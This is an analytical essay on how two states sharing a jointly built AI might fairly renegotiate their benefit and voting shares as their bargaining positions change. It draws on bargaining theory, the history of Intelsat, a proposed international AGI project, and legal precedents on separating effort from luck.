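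Under the theorem, A gains extra weight by winning a bet that both partners accepted, not as a reward for good judgment in itself. If A forecasts well, the AI has reason to use A's forecasts, but that is no reason to count A's interests for more.

The bet is also worse than Alice and Bob think. Cutting the cake in half gives them 40 units between them, whereas the bet gives one of them 30 and the other nothing. Each expects 27 only because they disagree about the cake's color, and they can't both be right. If the cake is equally likely to be red or green, each gets 15 on average. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still see no reason to change their own, which is a strong assumption to make about two states that are about to stake their influence over an AI on who is right.

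Small differences in accuracy also add up. Suppose A gives a 60% chance to each of ten independent events, B gives each one 40%, and all ten happen. A's weight rises from 50% to more than 98%, leaving B with almost no influence. Critch and Russell note that such a contract depends on the principals' willingness to uphold it after they learn who won. They leave the case where principals keep some control over the AI for future work. In that case, A could predict growth in its own industries and then use the AI to produce that growth.

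Finally, the theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. A policy that favors A by 90 to 10 before the AI has observed anything can also be Pareto-optimal, so the partners still have to bargain over the weights. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two nations in this position. If they can't find terms that both prefer to building separate systems, they won't build a shared AI.

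### Sharing before anyone knows who will win

A and B may have a reason to settle their shares early even if they agree about the odds. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and one of them will gain a lead large enough to take nearly everything, leaving the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Each has an even chance of winning and cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

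On this scale, known as logarithmic utility, 10,000 units score 4 and 1 unit scores 0. The gamble has an average score of 2, the same as 100 units for certain. If the two powers agreed to share equally, each would have 5,000 units, which is fifty times those 100 units.

The gain from the deal depends on how cautious a power is and how much is at stake. A power that valued every unit equally would consider the gamble worth 5,000.5 units and very slightly prefer it to the deal. When A and B faced an even chance of 65 or 35 units, a guaranteed 50 was only a small improvement.

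A deal's surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received the least it would accept. It shrinks as one side pulls ahead:

| Favorite's chance of winning | Least the favorite would accept | Least the other side would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Once the favorite's chance of winning passes about 92%, the favorite would rather race than split equally. Both sides would still prefer some unequal deal to a race, but the favorite's share has to grow as its chance of winning rises.

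Waiting lowers the expected surplus even when the odds are already uneven, because the surplus falls faster as the favorite pulls further ahead. When the favorite's chance is 80%, the surplus is about 8,409 units. If that chance will move to either 70% or 90% over the next year, with equal probability, the expected surplus at the end of the year is about 7,685 units. The weaker side has more reason to hurry. If the favorite wants to hold out, the weaker side can offer it a larger part of today's surplus to sign now.

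An early deal of this kind is a promise that shares will not follow strength. The winner would have to keep that promise even though the loser would have almost no means of enforcing it. Forethought accepts that sanctions and a damaged reputation would mean little to such a winner. It considers having the two powers grow in step, each ready to retaliate if the other takes too much. Each could also install AI systems that would punish its own side for breaking the deal, or the two could build a joint force to defend the deal. But these mechanisms would be largely untested, and a power might secretly develop the technology it needed to break away. Forethought is fairly unsure whether such a deal would be possible, though more hopeful than not.

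A shared AI may make the promise easier to keep, because the partners can build equal weights into the system. If neither partner can run a copy alone, the stronger one can't take more just by changing its mind. The stronger partner could still build a rival AI, and the weaker partner would then need one of the other remedies.

States may find a shorter agreement easier to sign. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. But Forethought warns that if one party is stronger when a fixed term ends, the new terms will reflect its strength, and much of the benefit of agreeing early will be lost. The parties may also race to be stronger by that date. The time limits that Koremenos studied therefore have a drawback when the parties expect their relative power to change a lot.

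### How Intelsat moved its members' shares

Intelsat was an international organization that owned and ran a global system of communications satellites. Its members at first put off deciding their long-term shares and later used a formula to set them.

Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) sets out the interim terms of 1964. Each member's quota determined its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The US member, a private company called Comsat, had 61%, and Britain was next with 8.4%. Quotas shrank as new members joined, but the newcomers could hold no more than 17% together, so Comsat's quota would stay above half. For the most important decisions, such as the type of satellite, Comsat needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. The agreement also required a conference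 on permanent terms, and those terms had to protect the money members had already invested.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why this suited both sides. The US wanted a system quickly and wanted control while the members made the early technical choices. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they lacked the technology. Since everyone expected the US lead to shrink, they could hope for better terms later. The US tried to prolong the interim period as much as possible, and delay helped it because the old terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them. The permanent terms took effect in February 1973, although the members had aimed for January 1970.

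The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) and the accompanying operating agreement contain those terms. Each member's investment share now equaled its percentage of the members' total use of the satellites. Intelsat measured use by the charges each member owed for the previous six months and recalculated the shares every March 1.

Under this rule, a member that grew stronger got a larger share only if its part of the traffic grew too. If it launched its own satellites and moved its traffic to them, its fallback improved but its share of Intelsat fell. Under the standard bargaining formula, a better fallback raises a party's share. If A and B had a rule like Intelsat's, A's 50 units would not in themselves raise its share, and its share would fall if it earned them on a system of its own.

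The annual reset kept each change small and could raise or lower a member's share, so a member that got ahead one year could not make its lead permanent. If B learned to use the AI as well as A, its share would recover the following March without waiting for a new agreement.

Members whose shares rose paid for the increase, and the money went to members whose shares fell. A member could decline an increase only if others were willing to take it. No share could fall below 0.05%.

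Under such a rule, B would at least be paid for what it gave up, but the price might be much too low. Intelsat valued its assets at their original cost minus depreciation and debts. Suppose the shared AI cost 300 units to build and now has a book value of 150. If A's share rises from 50% to 60%, A pays B 15 units and collects another 10 units a year, so it recovers its money in 18 months. The low price mattered less for Intelsat because its shares were not meant to earn large profits. Charges were supposed to cover costs and pay members a return close to the market cost of money, with an allowance for risk. Members benefited mainly by using the satellites, and everyone paid the same rate for the same type of use. If a shared AI earns far more than it cost, the partners should base the price on what a share is worth.

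Another advantage of charging for use was that a member could not cheaply inflate its share by sending pointless traffic, as A could with a shared AI that was free to use.

Votes on Intelsat's board depended on a narrower measure of use, mainly international traffic. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors split any excess equally. If one governor represented 60% of the qualifying use and sat with 20 others, it would cast 40% and each of the others would gain one percentage point. Even with 40%, a governor could not block a decision alone, because the board could act without regard to voting shares if all but three governors agreed. A member could therefore keep increasing its use and investment without gaining ever more control. This cap would not work for two principals, since limiting A to 40% would give B 60%. The closest equivalent is a limit of 50%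 each.

Members also disagreed about what should count as use. In *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), Canada's representative recalled that counting domestic traffic in 1964 would have entitled the US and Canada to about 99% of the investment. Kuwait's delegation warned that basing shares purely on use would let fewer than ten countries control more than two thirds of them. Kuwait proposed dividing 40% of the shares equally and the rest by use, which would have reduced the US share from 31.6% to 19.6% in its example. Under this rule, if A accounted for 60% of the shared AI's use, it would get 56% of the shares.

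Australia's representative objected to any automatic change in a member's quota "merely by the accident of traffic incidence" elsewhere in the world. B could say something similar about A's well-suited industries, although Australia seems to have worried more about paying for increases it did not want. The final terms counted all domestic traffic toward investment but excluded most of it from votes. This met Canada's concern about control better than its concern about ownership.

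The US share eventually fell a long way. According to GAO, the US government's audit agency, Comsat held 19% in the mid-1990s, still more than any other member. The reset could also raise the US share. Aviation Week's *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%* reported an increase of about 2% from the year before. The long decline shows that a powerful founder can stay in a partnership for decades while its share shrinks. It doesn't show that the rule was fair, since the US had already gotten much of what it wanted in the early years.

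### An AGI project with its final terms left open

Forethought modeled its January 2026 proposal for an international AGI project on Intelsat. The US would receive 52% of the equity, and the other founding members, such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would share 15%. The project would reserve 10% for countries that agreed to stop training frontier models, and countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. The members would have to agree on final terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

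The proposal has no annual reset, so a country that became rich by using the AGI would not automatically gain votes before the final talks. But because companies can't vote, the US could hold more than 52% of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, and the project scaled the countries' votes up to 100%, the US would hold 67.5%, just over the two thirds required for major decisions. The proposal's summary prevents the US from making those decisions alone by also requiring the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

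The draft treaty also doesn't specify a baseline for the final talks, or what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the interim terms continued, as they did at Intelsat, the US would negotiate while holding majority control. It could also block any amendment it disliked, since amendments need two thirds of the votes.

The members could instead measure their gains against a fallback, meaning what each would have if the project broke up. Several safeguards in the proposal would affect that fallback. Half of the computing power would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centers. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could use the model unless two thirds of the founders agreed, which means six of the nine on the suggested list. The US could not then leave with a working copy, so its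 fallback would be weaker than its technical lead suggests. If it seized the data centers and broke the encryption, its fallback would be much stronger.

A third possible baseline is what each country could have achieved if the project had never existed. Forethought already uses a similar comparison to defend the 52%, arguing that the US is dominant in AI and that the most likely alternative to an international project also involves US domination. This is a good argument about what the US would accept, but it defends the share's fairness by appealing to threat advantage. If the members reasoned the same way after AGI, the US might claim considerably more than 52%.

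Intelsat's members postponed their permanent terms when they all expected the strongest member's lead to shrink. Forethought's study of Intelsat notes that the US may be less willing to give up later influence if its dominance in AI is growing. In that case, the other countries should also worry about postponement, because they would be negotiating after the uncertainty that made a generous deal attractive had disappeared. Forethought favors waiting because it thinks members should avoid locking in major decisions where possible. Members could do this and still protect the weaker ones by choosing the baseline now and leaving the other terms open. For instance, the treaty could exclude from the final talks any bargaining strength a member gained through the project.

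### Whether prior consent makes the new shares fair

Suppose A and B agreed in the first year that shares would follow fallbacks, and the rule now gives A 65 units. If each had an equal chance of growing, B has little ground for complaint, because it accepted the risk and would have received the 65 units if it had grown instead. This resembles option luck, and A's claim is much stronger than if A had first proposed the rule in the fifth year.

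However, consent alone doesn't determine which rule is fair. In Forethought's example with even odds, both powers would rather accept almost any split, from 1% to 99%, than race. They could freely agree to 5,000 units each, or to 9,800 for one and 200 for the other. Once the favorite has a 90% chance of winning, the weaker side would rather accept 3 units out of 10,000 than race. Its consent would show only that 3 units were better than no deal, as Poor's $100 was in Luban's example.

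A rule can also apply the same terms to both parties and still favor one of them. With equal chances of getting 65 or 35, each partner expects 50. But if A's industries give it an 80% chance of coming out ahead, A expects 59 and B expects 41. B may have signed without objecting, but the rule gives A an average of 9 extra units for an advantage A already had. B's consent is an even weaker justification if A knew the odds and B did not.

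The arbitrator needs a way to tell an unfair bargain from a fair bet that B happened to lose. Forethought suggests letting people void an early deal if a party seriously misjudged the terms given what it could have known at the time, but not merely because it regrets the outcome. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake, and from some extremely one-sided ones, but not for poor judgment alone. The arbitrator would ask what A and B each knew in the first year about their own prospects and what B would have lost by refusing to sign, without treating A's success in the fifth year as evidence either way.

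Consent also doesn't bind those who had no part in the agreement, such as a country the founders left out. Forethought describes its suggested group of founders as "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible option.

An unequal start doesn't have to invalidate what the partners agreed for later. The Europeans accepted Comsat's 61% when they had no real alternative, but they also secured a promise of new terms, and those terms replaced the old quotas with shares based on use. An arbitrator could similarly correct A and B's starting shares and keep their rule for later changes. In the case where A starts with a fallback of 40 and a share of 60, suppose the partners agreed that A's share would rise by half of any later improvement in its fallback. When A's fallback reaches 50, its share rises to 65, but it would be 55 if the arbitrator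 had reset the starting shares to 50/50. A would keep the 5 units the rule gives it for its growth but lose the 10 it got for being stronger at the start.

Prior consent is a weaker defense when the partners bet their influence over the AI. If B loses a bet over benefits, it gets fewer units but can still vote for a different rule next time. But B may be unable to recover if it loses nearly all its weight in the AI's objective, which could happen after A predicts just ten events slightly better. The partners could guarantee each other a minimum weight. This would rule out some bets that are optimal under Critch and Russell's theorem, so both might expect slightly less benefit when they sign, but B would still have a say when they renegotiate.

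## What each principle would count at renegotiation

If A and B never signed a rule for later changes, the arbitrator has to choose a baseline in the fifth year. She would count a different part of A's 30 new units under each principle. Under the Nash rule, every unit she counts raises A's share by half a unit, so the dispute about benefits could change A's share by up to 15 units a year.

| What counts | Baseline (A, B) | A's share | Who would defend it | What she must measure |
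|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original fallbacks | (20, 20) | 50 | Someone who shares Rawls's objection to threat advantage | The fallbacks in the first year |
| Also the 6 units of unconnected growth | (26, 20) | 53 | Someone who thinks a joint asset should not strengthen one owner against the other | What A would have had without the AI |
| Also the 12 units from effort | (38, 20) | 59 | Someone who thinks A deserves the results of its work | How much of the gain came from that work |
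| Also the 6 units from the gamble | (44, 20) | 62 | A luck egalitarian who treats the unconnected growth as A's choice | Whether B had an equally good offer |
| Everything, including the 6 units from fit | (50, 20) | 65 | A supporter of mutual advantage, if A did not harm B | What A could really get alone today |

The original fallbacks are the easiest to establish, because the partners can write them down when they sign, before either knows who will benefit from the figures. If they didn't record them, A may now insist that its fallback was always 30. With this baseline, A gets no reward at renewal for having retrained its industries, though it keeps whatever it earned from them in the meantime. It still gets half of anything it adds to the joint total.

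If only growth unconnected to the AI counts, A will say that most of its growth would have happened anyway, and B will say that hardly any would have. A also has a reason to put its best people on projects that don't use the AI, which is an odd thing for the partners to encourage. Dividing the 24 AI-related units equally under the *O'Brien* rule also gave A 53.

Counting effort gives A a reason to work hard with the AI, but also to run training courses mainly to show the arbitrator. B can reply that A's industries made the work easy. If the arbitrator credits A with only 9 of the 12 units, A's share is 57.5, or 56 if she also adds the remaining 3 to B's fallback. A luck egalitarian who counted the effort and the gamble but not the unconnected growth would also arrive at 59, so two arbitrators could agree on the award for different reasons.

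The gamble needs careful accounting because A will remember its wins better than its losses. Suppose the venture that costs 2 units and pays 8 has only a one-fifth chance of success, so that it loses 0.4 units a year on average. If the arbitrator counted wins and ignored losses, the venture would still raise A's expected share by 0.6, and A would have a reason to take bad risks.

If all of A's power counts, nobody has to trace what caused its growth. B can still dispute the figure of 50, especially if it depends on a partnership with another state that A hasn't yet signed.

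### Work on the joint project and work on a fallback

If everything counts, A gains half a unit whether it adds one unit to the joint total or to its own fallback. B gains half a unit when the joint total grows by one, but loses half a unit when A's fallback does.

Suppose each partner can move engineers from joint work to its own projects. When one does, the partnership loses 4 units a year and that partner's fallback rises by 10. If both fallbacks start at 20 and only A does this, A would get 53 and B 43. B would do better to copy A, and then each would get 46, less than the 50 each would have had if neither had moved its engineers. If the baseline stays at (20, 20), moving the engineers lowers A's share from 50 to 48, so A has no reason to do it.

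*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) studies this problem with two parties who spend resources on "guns" before dividing some land. The guns can stand for lobbying or legal costs. The paper compares the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules with an equal sacrifice rule, under which both parties fall short of the most they could get by the same amount. Identical parties arm most under the egalitarian rule, which responds most to their fallbacks, and least under equal sacrifice. Each party gets half the land under all three rules, so both are better off when they spend less on guns.

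For a fixed number of units, all three rules give the same split, so A and B would have to change the baseline, rather than the rule, to reduce the waste. According to *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, the Nash rule always leads to some arming, while other rules can remove the need to arm when the gains from trade are large.

These results give the partners a self-interested reason to ignore changes in fallbacks, though it is strongest in the first year. The proof assumes identical parties. In simulations, Anbarci and colleagues found that the ranking survived moderate differences between the parties but could fail when they were large. Retraining is also more useful than guns because it makes A richer as well as harder to bargain with, so the partners would not want a rule that stopped it altogether.

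### Estimating what A would have had without the AI

Researchers have trouble measuring what AI adds even to single tasks. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, began an experiment in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed left some tasks off their lists for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

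For ten programmers who had also taken part in an earlier study, AI seemed to cut working time by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For new participants, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because the study was missing the people and tasks that gained most from AI. It expected this problem to get worse as AI improved.

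After five years with a powerful shared AI, A may have few businesses left that work without it, probably the ones it would help least. Studying them would understate the AI's contribution and so overstate what A would have had without it. If the estimated contribution were 16 units instead of 24, the baseline would be (34, 20) and A would get 57 instead of 53.

Asking A's managers how much the AI helped might not be much better. When the AI company Anthropic cited an internal survey on how its staff used its models, METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk level. Its reasons included the sample size, the framing of the questions and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. A's managers would also know which answer would bring their country more units.

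Damages experts have more experience with such estimates. They describe a "but-for" world, which is the same as the actual one except for the disputed event and its consequences. Wolters Kluwer's *Actions for damages*, which summarizes a European Commission guide, reports that the most common methods use comparisons with actual markets. *Reference Guide on Estimation of Economic Damages* (Allen, Brain and Lacerda, 2025) explains two such methods that the arbitrator could adapt.

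A before-and-after comparison would project A's growth from the years before the AI. If A had been growing by 1.2 units a year, it would have added 6 in five years. This estimate goes wrong if something else changed in the meantime, such as the price of A's exports.

A difference-in-differences comparison would compare A with a similar country, C, that had no access to the AI. If C grew by 6 units while A grew by 30, the estimate of the AI's effect on A is 24 units. The method assumes that A and C would otherwise have grown by the same amount and that the AI had no effect on C, which is unlikely if the two countries compete. Suppose C would have grown by 10 units, but A's firms used the AI to win some of its customers. The right baseline is then (30, 20), and A should get 55. Allen and colleagues warn of a similar error in price-fixing cases, where an expert may estimate a product's normal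 price from the cost of a material, even though the cartel itself has raised or lowered that cost.

Even with better data, A and B could disagree about which alternative to compare A's position with. In one of the guide's examples, a copier company has used unlawful long-term contracts to keep out a rival. The rival calculates its losses by assuming that the company had no contracts with its customers, while the company assumes that it used shorter, lawful ones. Similarly, B might compare A's position with a world without any AI, while A might say that it would have bought a commercial system. If that system would have given A 10 of the 24 units, the baseline is (36, 20) and A's share is 58. The guide treats the choice as generally a legal question, so A and B would do well to specify the alternative in their agreement.

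### Separating A's work from its luck

Divorce courts sometimes have to decide whether a business grew because of its owner's work or because of luck. When Harold and Sue Ann Hamm divorced in Oklahoma, he held 68% of Continental Resources, an oil company whose value had risen about 400-fold during their 26-year marriage. He had owned most of his assets before the wedding. Under state law, she could claim part of those assets' growth only if it came from either spouse's efforts, skills or money.

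Verdict's *Who Gets the Black Gold?* (2014) explains that this rule leads successful owners to argue that their companies did well in spite of them. Hamm's lawyers credited passive factors such as the price of oil, while his wife's lawyers praised his management. Reuters' *Divorce trial of Continental CEO ends, with billions at stake* (2014) reports that Hamm's company rewrote the history on its website, removing references to being the first to discover a major oilfield.

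The judge found that Hamm had played a central role. But he faulted the experts for Hamm's wife for not separating Hamm's contribution from that of other managers, and he also credited oil prices and new technology, according to *Continental Resources CEO ordered to pay $995 million in divorce* (Schneyer, 2014). *The Billion-Dollar Divorce* (Hofstein, 2015) reports that the court attributed the vast majority of the growth to passive forces. Hamm's wife received about $1 billion, half of what the court counted as marital property. Her lawyers had valued the marital estate at $17 billion or more.

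A would argue the opposite of what Hamm argued if the arbitrator rewarded effort, and much the same as Hamm if she gave B part of whatever A gained through the AI. The burden of proof could then matter as much as the principle. If A had to prove its effort and could document only 4 of the 12 units, the baseline would be (30, 20) and A would get 55 instead of 59. Joint records from the first year would help, because neither partner would yet know which argument it would want to make.

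California courts have used two shortcuts for this problem, both described by the Supreme Court of California in *Beam v. Bank of America* (1971). The first credits the property a spouse already owned with a normal return and attributes the rest of the growth to that spouse's work. The second values the work at its market price and attributes the rest to the property. A court may use whichever formula does "substantial justice" between the spouses.

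Mr. Beam had inherited about $1.6 million and managed it himself through 29 years of marriage. At 7% simple interest, it would have grown to about $4.2 million if the family had spent nothing. His estate and all the family's spending together came to less than $4 million, so under the normal-return formula, none of the gain came from his work. Mrs. Beam preferred the market-price formula and valued his work at $17,000 a year, but the court first deducted the family's ordinary expenses of $24,000 a year, which left nothing to divide.

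A's award could differ greatly between the two formulas. Suppose similar users who did little retraining gained 6 units from the AI. The normal-return formula would credit A's work with the other 18, including the 6 it won by gambling, and A would get 62. If A could have hired outside trainers to do the same work for 5 units a year, the market-price formula would credit its work with 5, and A would get 55.5. The stipulated credit of 12 lies between these two credits. The formula for the remainder determines who gets any unexplained gain, so an arbitrator who chose it after seeing the results would in effect be choosing the award.

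### Devices that avoid choosing one baseline

The partners may never agree on what to count. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* warns that AI systems bargaining for different people may follow incompatible norms, even when several possible agreements would benefit everyone. If A's negotiators, human or artificial, demand 65 and B's demand 50, the demands exceed the total by 15. If negotiations broke down, the partners would lose the 30 units that cooperation adds.

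Several devices limit how far A's growth affects the new terms without requiring the partners to agree on its causes:

| Device | A's benefits | A's say | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let benefits follow fallbacks but fix say. | 65 | Half | A may use its benefits to buy influence. |
| Pass on a third of the gain. | 55 | 55%, if votes follow benefits | A will leave once its fallback passes 56. |
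| Cap every party's say. | 65 | No more than the cap | A cap does little with only two principals. |
| Make A pay for more say. | 65, less the price | More than half, if B sells | The price may be too low. |
| Give both partners the AI after a break-up. | 55 | Half, unless votes follow benefits | Cooperation adds only 10 units. |

The European Central Bank (ECB) partly separates money from votes. It adjusts each national central bank's share of its capital every five years, based on population and economic output, and the adjustment it announced in 2023 left rotating voting rights unchanged. After adding to its reserves, the ECB distributes its profits to the euro area's central banks in proportion to the capital they have paid in. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, held about 27% of the capital and received around €270 million of the €998 million distributed for 2012. But *Protocol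 (No. 3)*, which contains the ECB's statute, normally gives each member of its Governing Council one vote. Capital shares determine voting weight only on a list of financial matters, including the distribution of profits. A and B could similarly weight votes on the budget by benefits and keep equal votes on the AI's aims.

Passing on a set fraction of the gain also limits how much A benefits. The arbitrator would calculate the 15-unit increase under the Nash rule and give A a third of it. She would need to know A's fallback but not where it came from. The fraction should depend on how strong the temptation is to neglect joint work. In the earlier example, if A moves the engineers, it loses 2 units because the joint total shrinks and gains 5 because its fallback improves. If the agreement passes on less than 40% of that 5, A is better off leaving them where they are.

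A lower fraction also makes A more likely to leave. If the agreement passes on half, A gets 57.5 now and will stay until its fallback exceeds 60. That threshold falls to 56 if the agreement passes on a third, and to 50 if it passes on nothing. The partners can therefore choose a fraction by weighing waste against the risk of a break-up, although B could fairly object that this also rewards A for luck.

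A cap works better with more principals. Suppose a third joins and votes follow benefits, so that A has 60% and the others have 20% each. A can win any simple-majority vote alone. If A's share is capped at 40% and the excess is divided equally, as at Intelsat, the others have 30% each. A then needs the support of one of them to win, and the two together can outvote it.

If A can buy more votes, the price has to cover B's later losses. Suppose the extra votes would let A add 6 units to its fallback in each five-year term, and all of those gains count at renewal. B would lose 3 units a year in the next term and 6 a year in the one after, a total of 45. Intelsat priced shares by what the assets had cost, and that method would probably give B much less. If B insisted on the full 45, A would gain nothing from the purchase unless it could also run the AI better.

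Access after a break-up protects B only if B can use the system. A gets 55 if B's copy is worth an extra 20 units. If the copy were worth only 5 because B lacked the chips and trained staff to run it well, A would get 62.5. The clause should therefore cover computing power and staff training as well as the model.

### Whether benefits buy say anyway

If A's say stays fixed while its benefits grow, A may just get its way by other means. The United Nations Security Council is a good test because money doesn't give a country more votes there. Ten of its 15 members serve two-year terms. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) finds that a country's aid from the United States rises by 59% when it joins the council. The increase is larger in years with important diplomatic events, and it closely tracks when the country is elected and when it leaves.

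This pattern is strong evidence that the United States pays for influence, though it doesn't show how many votes the money changes. Payments can also be indirect. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* examines how the United States has bought votes with both its own aid and loans from the International Monetary Fund, and argues that powerful states prefer to pay indirectly when their own citizens would dislike the payment. A ban on payments from A to B might therefore miss a loan to B from a bank that A controls.

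Equal votes would still protect B. In the earlier choice about the AI's spare capacity, tools for A would move 3 units from B's share to A's, while the joint project would give each partner 2 more. B could veto the tools and would want at least 5 units to accept them, since it would lose 3 and forgo 2. A would gain only 1 more unit from the tools than from the joint project, so it could not offer B enough and still come out ahead.

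The objection is more serious if B's leaders will be out of office by the next renewal, or if B badly needs money now. They might then accept 2 units this year in exchange for a decision that makes B lose much more later. A temporary member of the Security Council is in a similar position when it votes on a crisis in a distant country, since most of the harm falls on others.

The partners could reduce this risk by letting B trade its vote on a single decision but never its veto, and by publishing every payment between them. They could also combine equal votes with a limit on how far benefits diverge. If benefits are split 55–45 rather than 65–35, A has less to spend on influence and B has less need to sell it. Equal votes are much easier to undermine when differences in benefits are unlimited, because A could also hire the best engineers and supply most of the information B uses to vote.

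### When B has become weaker

The partners may also reopen the agreement because one of them has become weaker. Suppose A has not grown, but an earthquake has cut B's fallback from 20 to 10. The AI still produces 100. A split based on the current fallbacks gives A 55 and B 45, so B gets 5 units a year less from the partnership, in addition to its losses from the earthquake.

A luck egalitarian would keep B's fallback at 20 if B could not have insured against the loss. Someone who shares Rawls's objection would also refuse to let A profit from B's weakness. Gauthier's proviso would not help B, because A did not cause the earthquake. If B wants the arbitrator to ignore its bad luck, it can't consistently ask her to count its good luck when it recovers and finds oil.

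Protecting B here is easier than ignoring A's growth, because B's decline doesn't improve A's alternative. A's fallback is still 20, so A does far better staying in the partnership with 50 than leaving, and A and B can keep the equal split without relying on A's goodwill.

The protection is limited if the earthquake also damages the joint project. Suppose A's fallback has risen to 50 and the AI's output has dropped to 80. An equal split would give each partner 40, so A would leave. B can get at most 30 without losing A, however strong B's moral claim to more is.

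The arbitrator would also have to separate misfortune from neglect. If B lost 6 of the 10 units to the earthquake and 4 because it failed to repair its power stations, she might restore only the 6. The baseline would then be (20, 16), and B would get 48. A guarantee that covered every loss would give B less reason to maintain its capacity. A guarantee that lasted one term would give B time to rebuild and let the partners check whether it had.

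B's say needs protection throughout, because a country that has just suffered a disaster may sell its veto for emergency aid and regret it for decades. The agreement could ban such sales during an emergency, or give B the right to buy the veto back at the same price.
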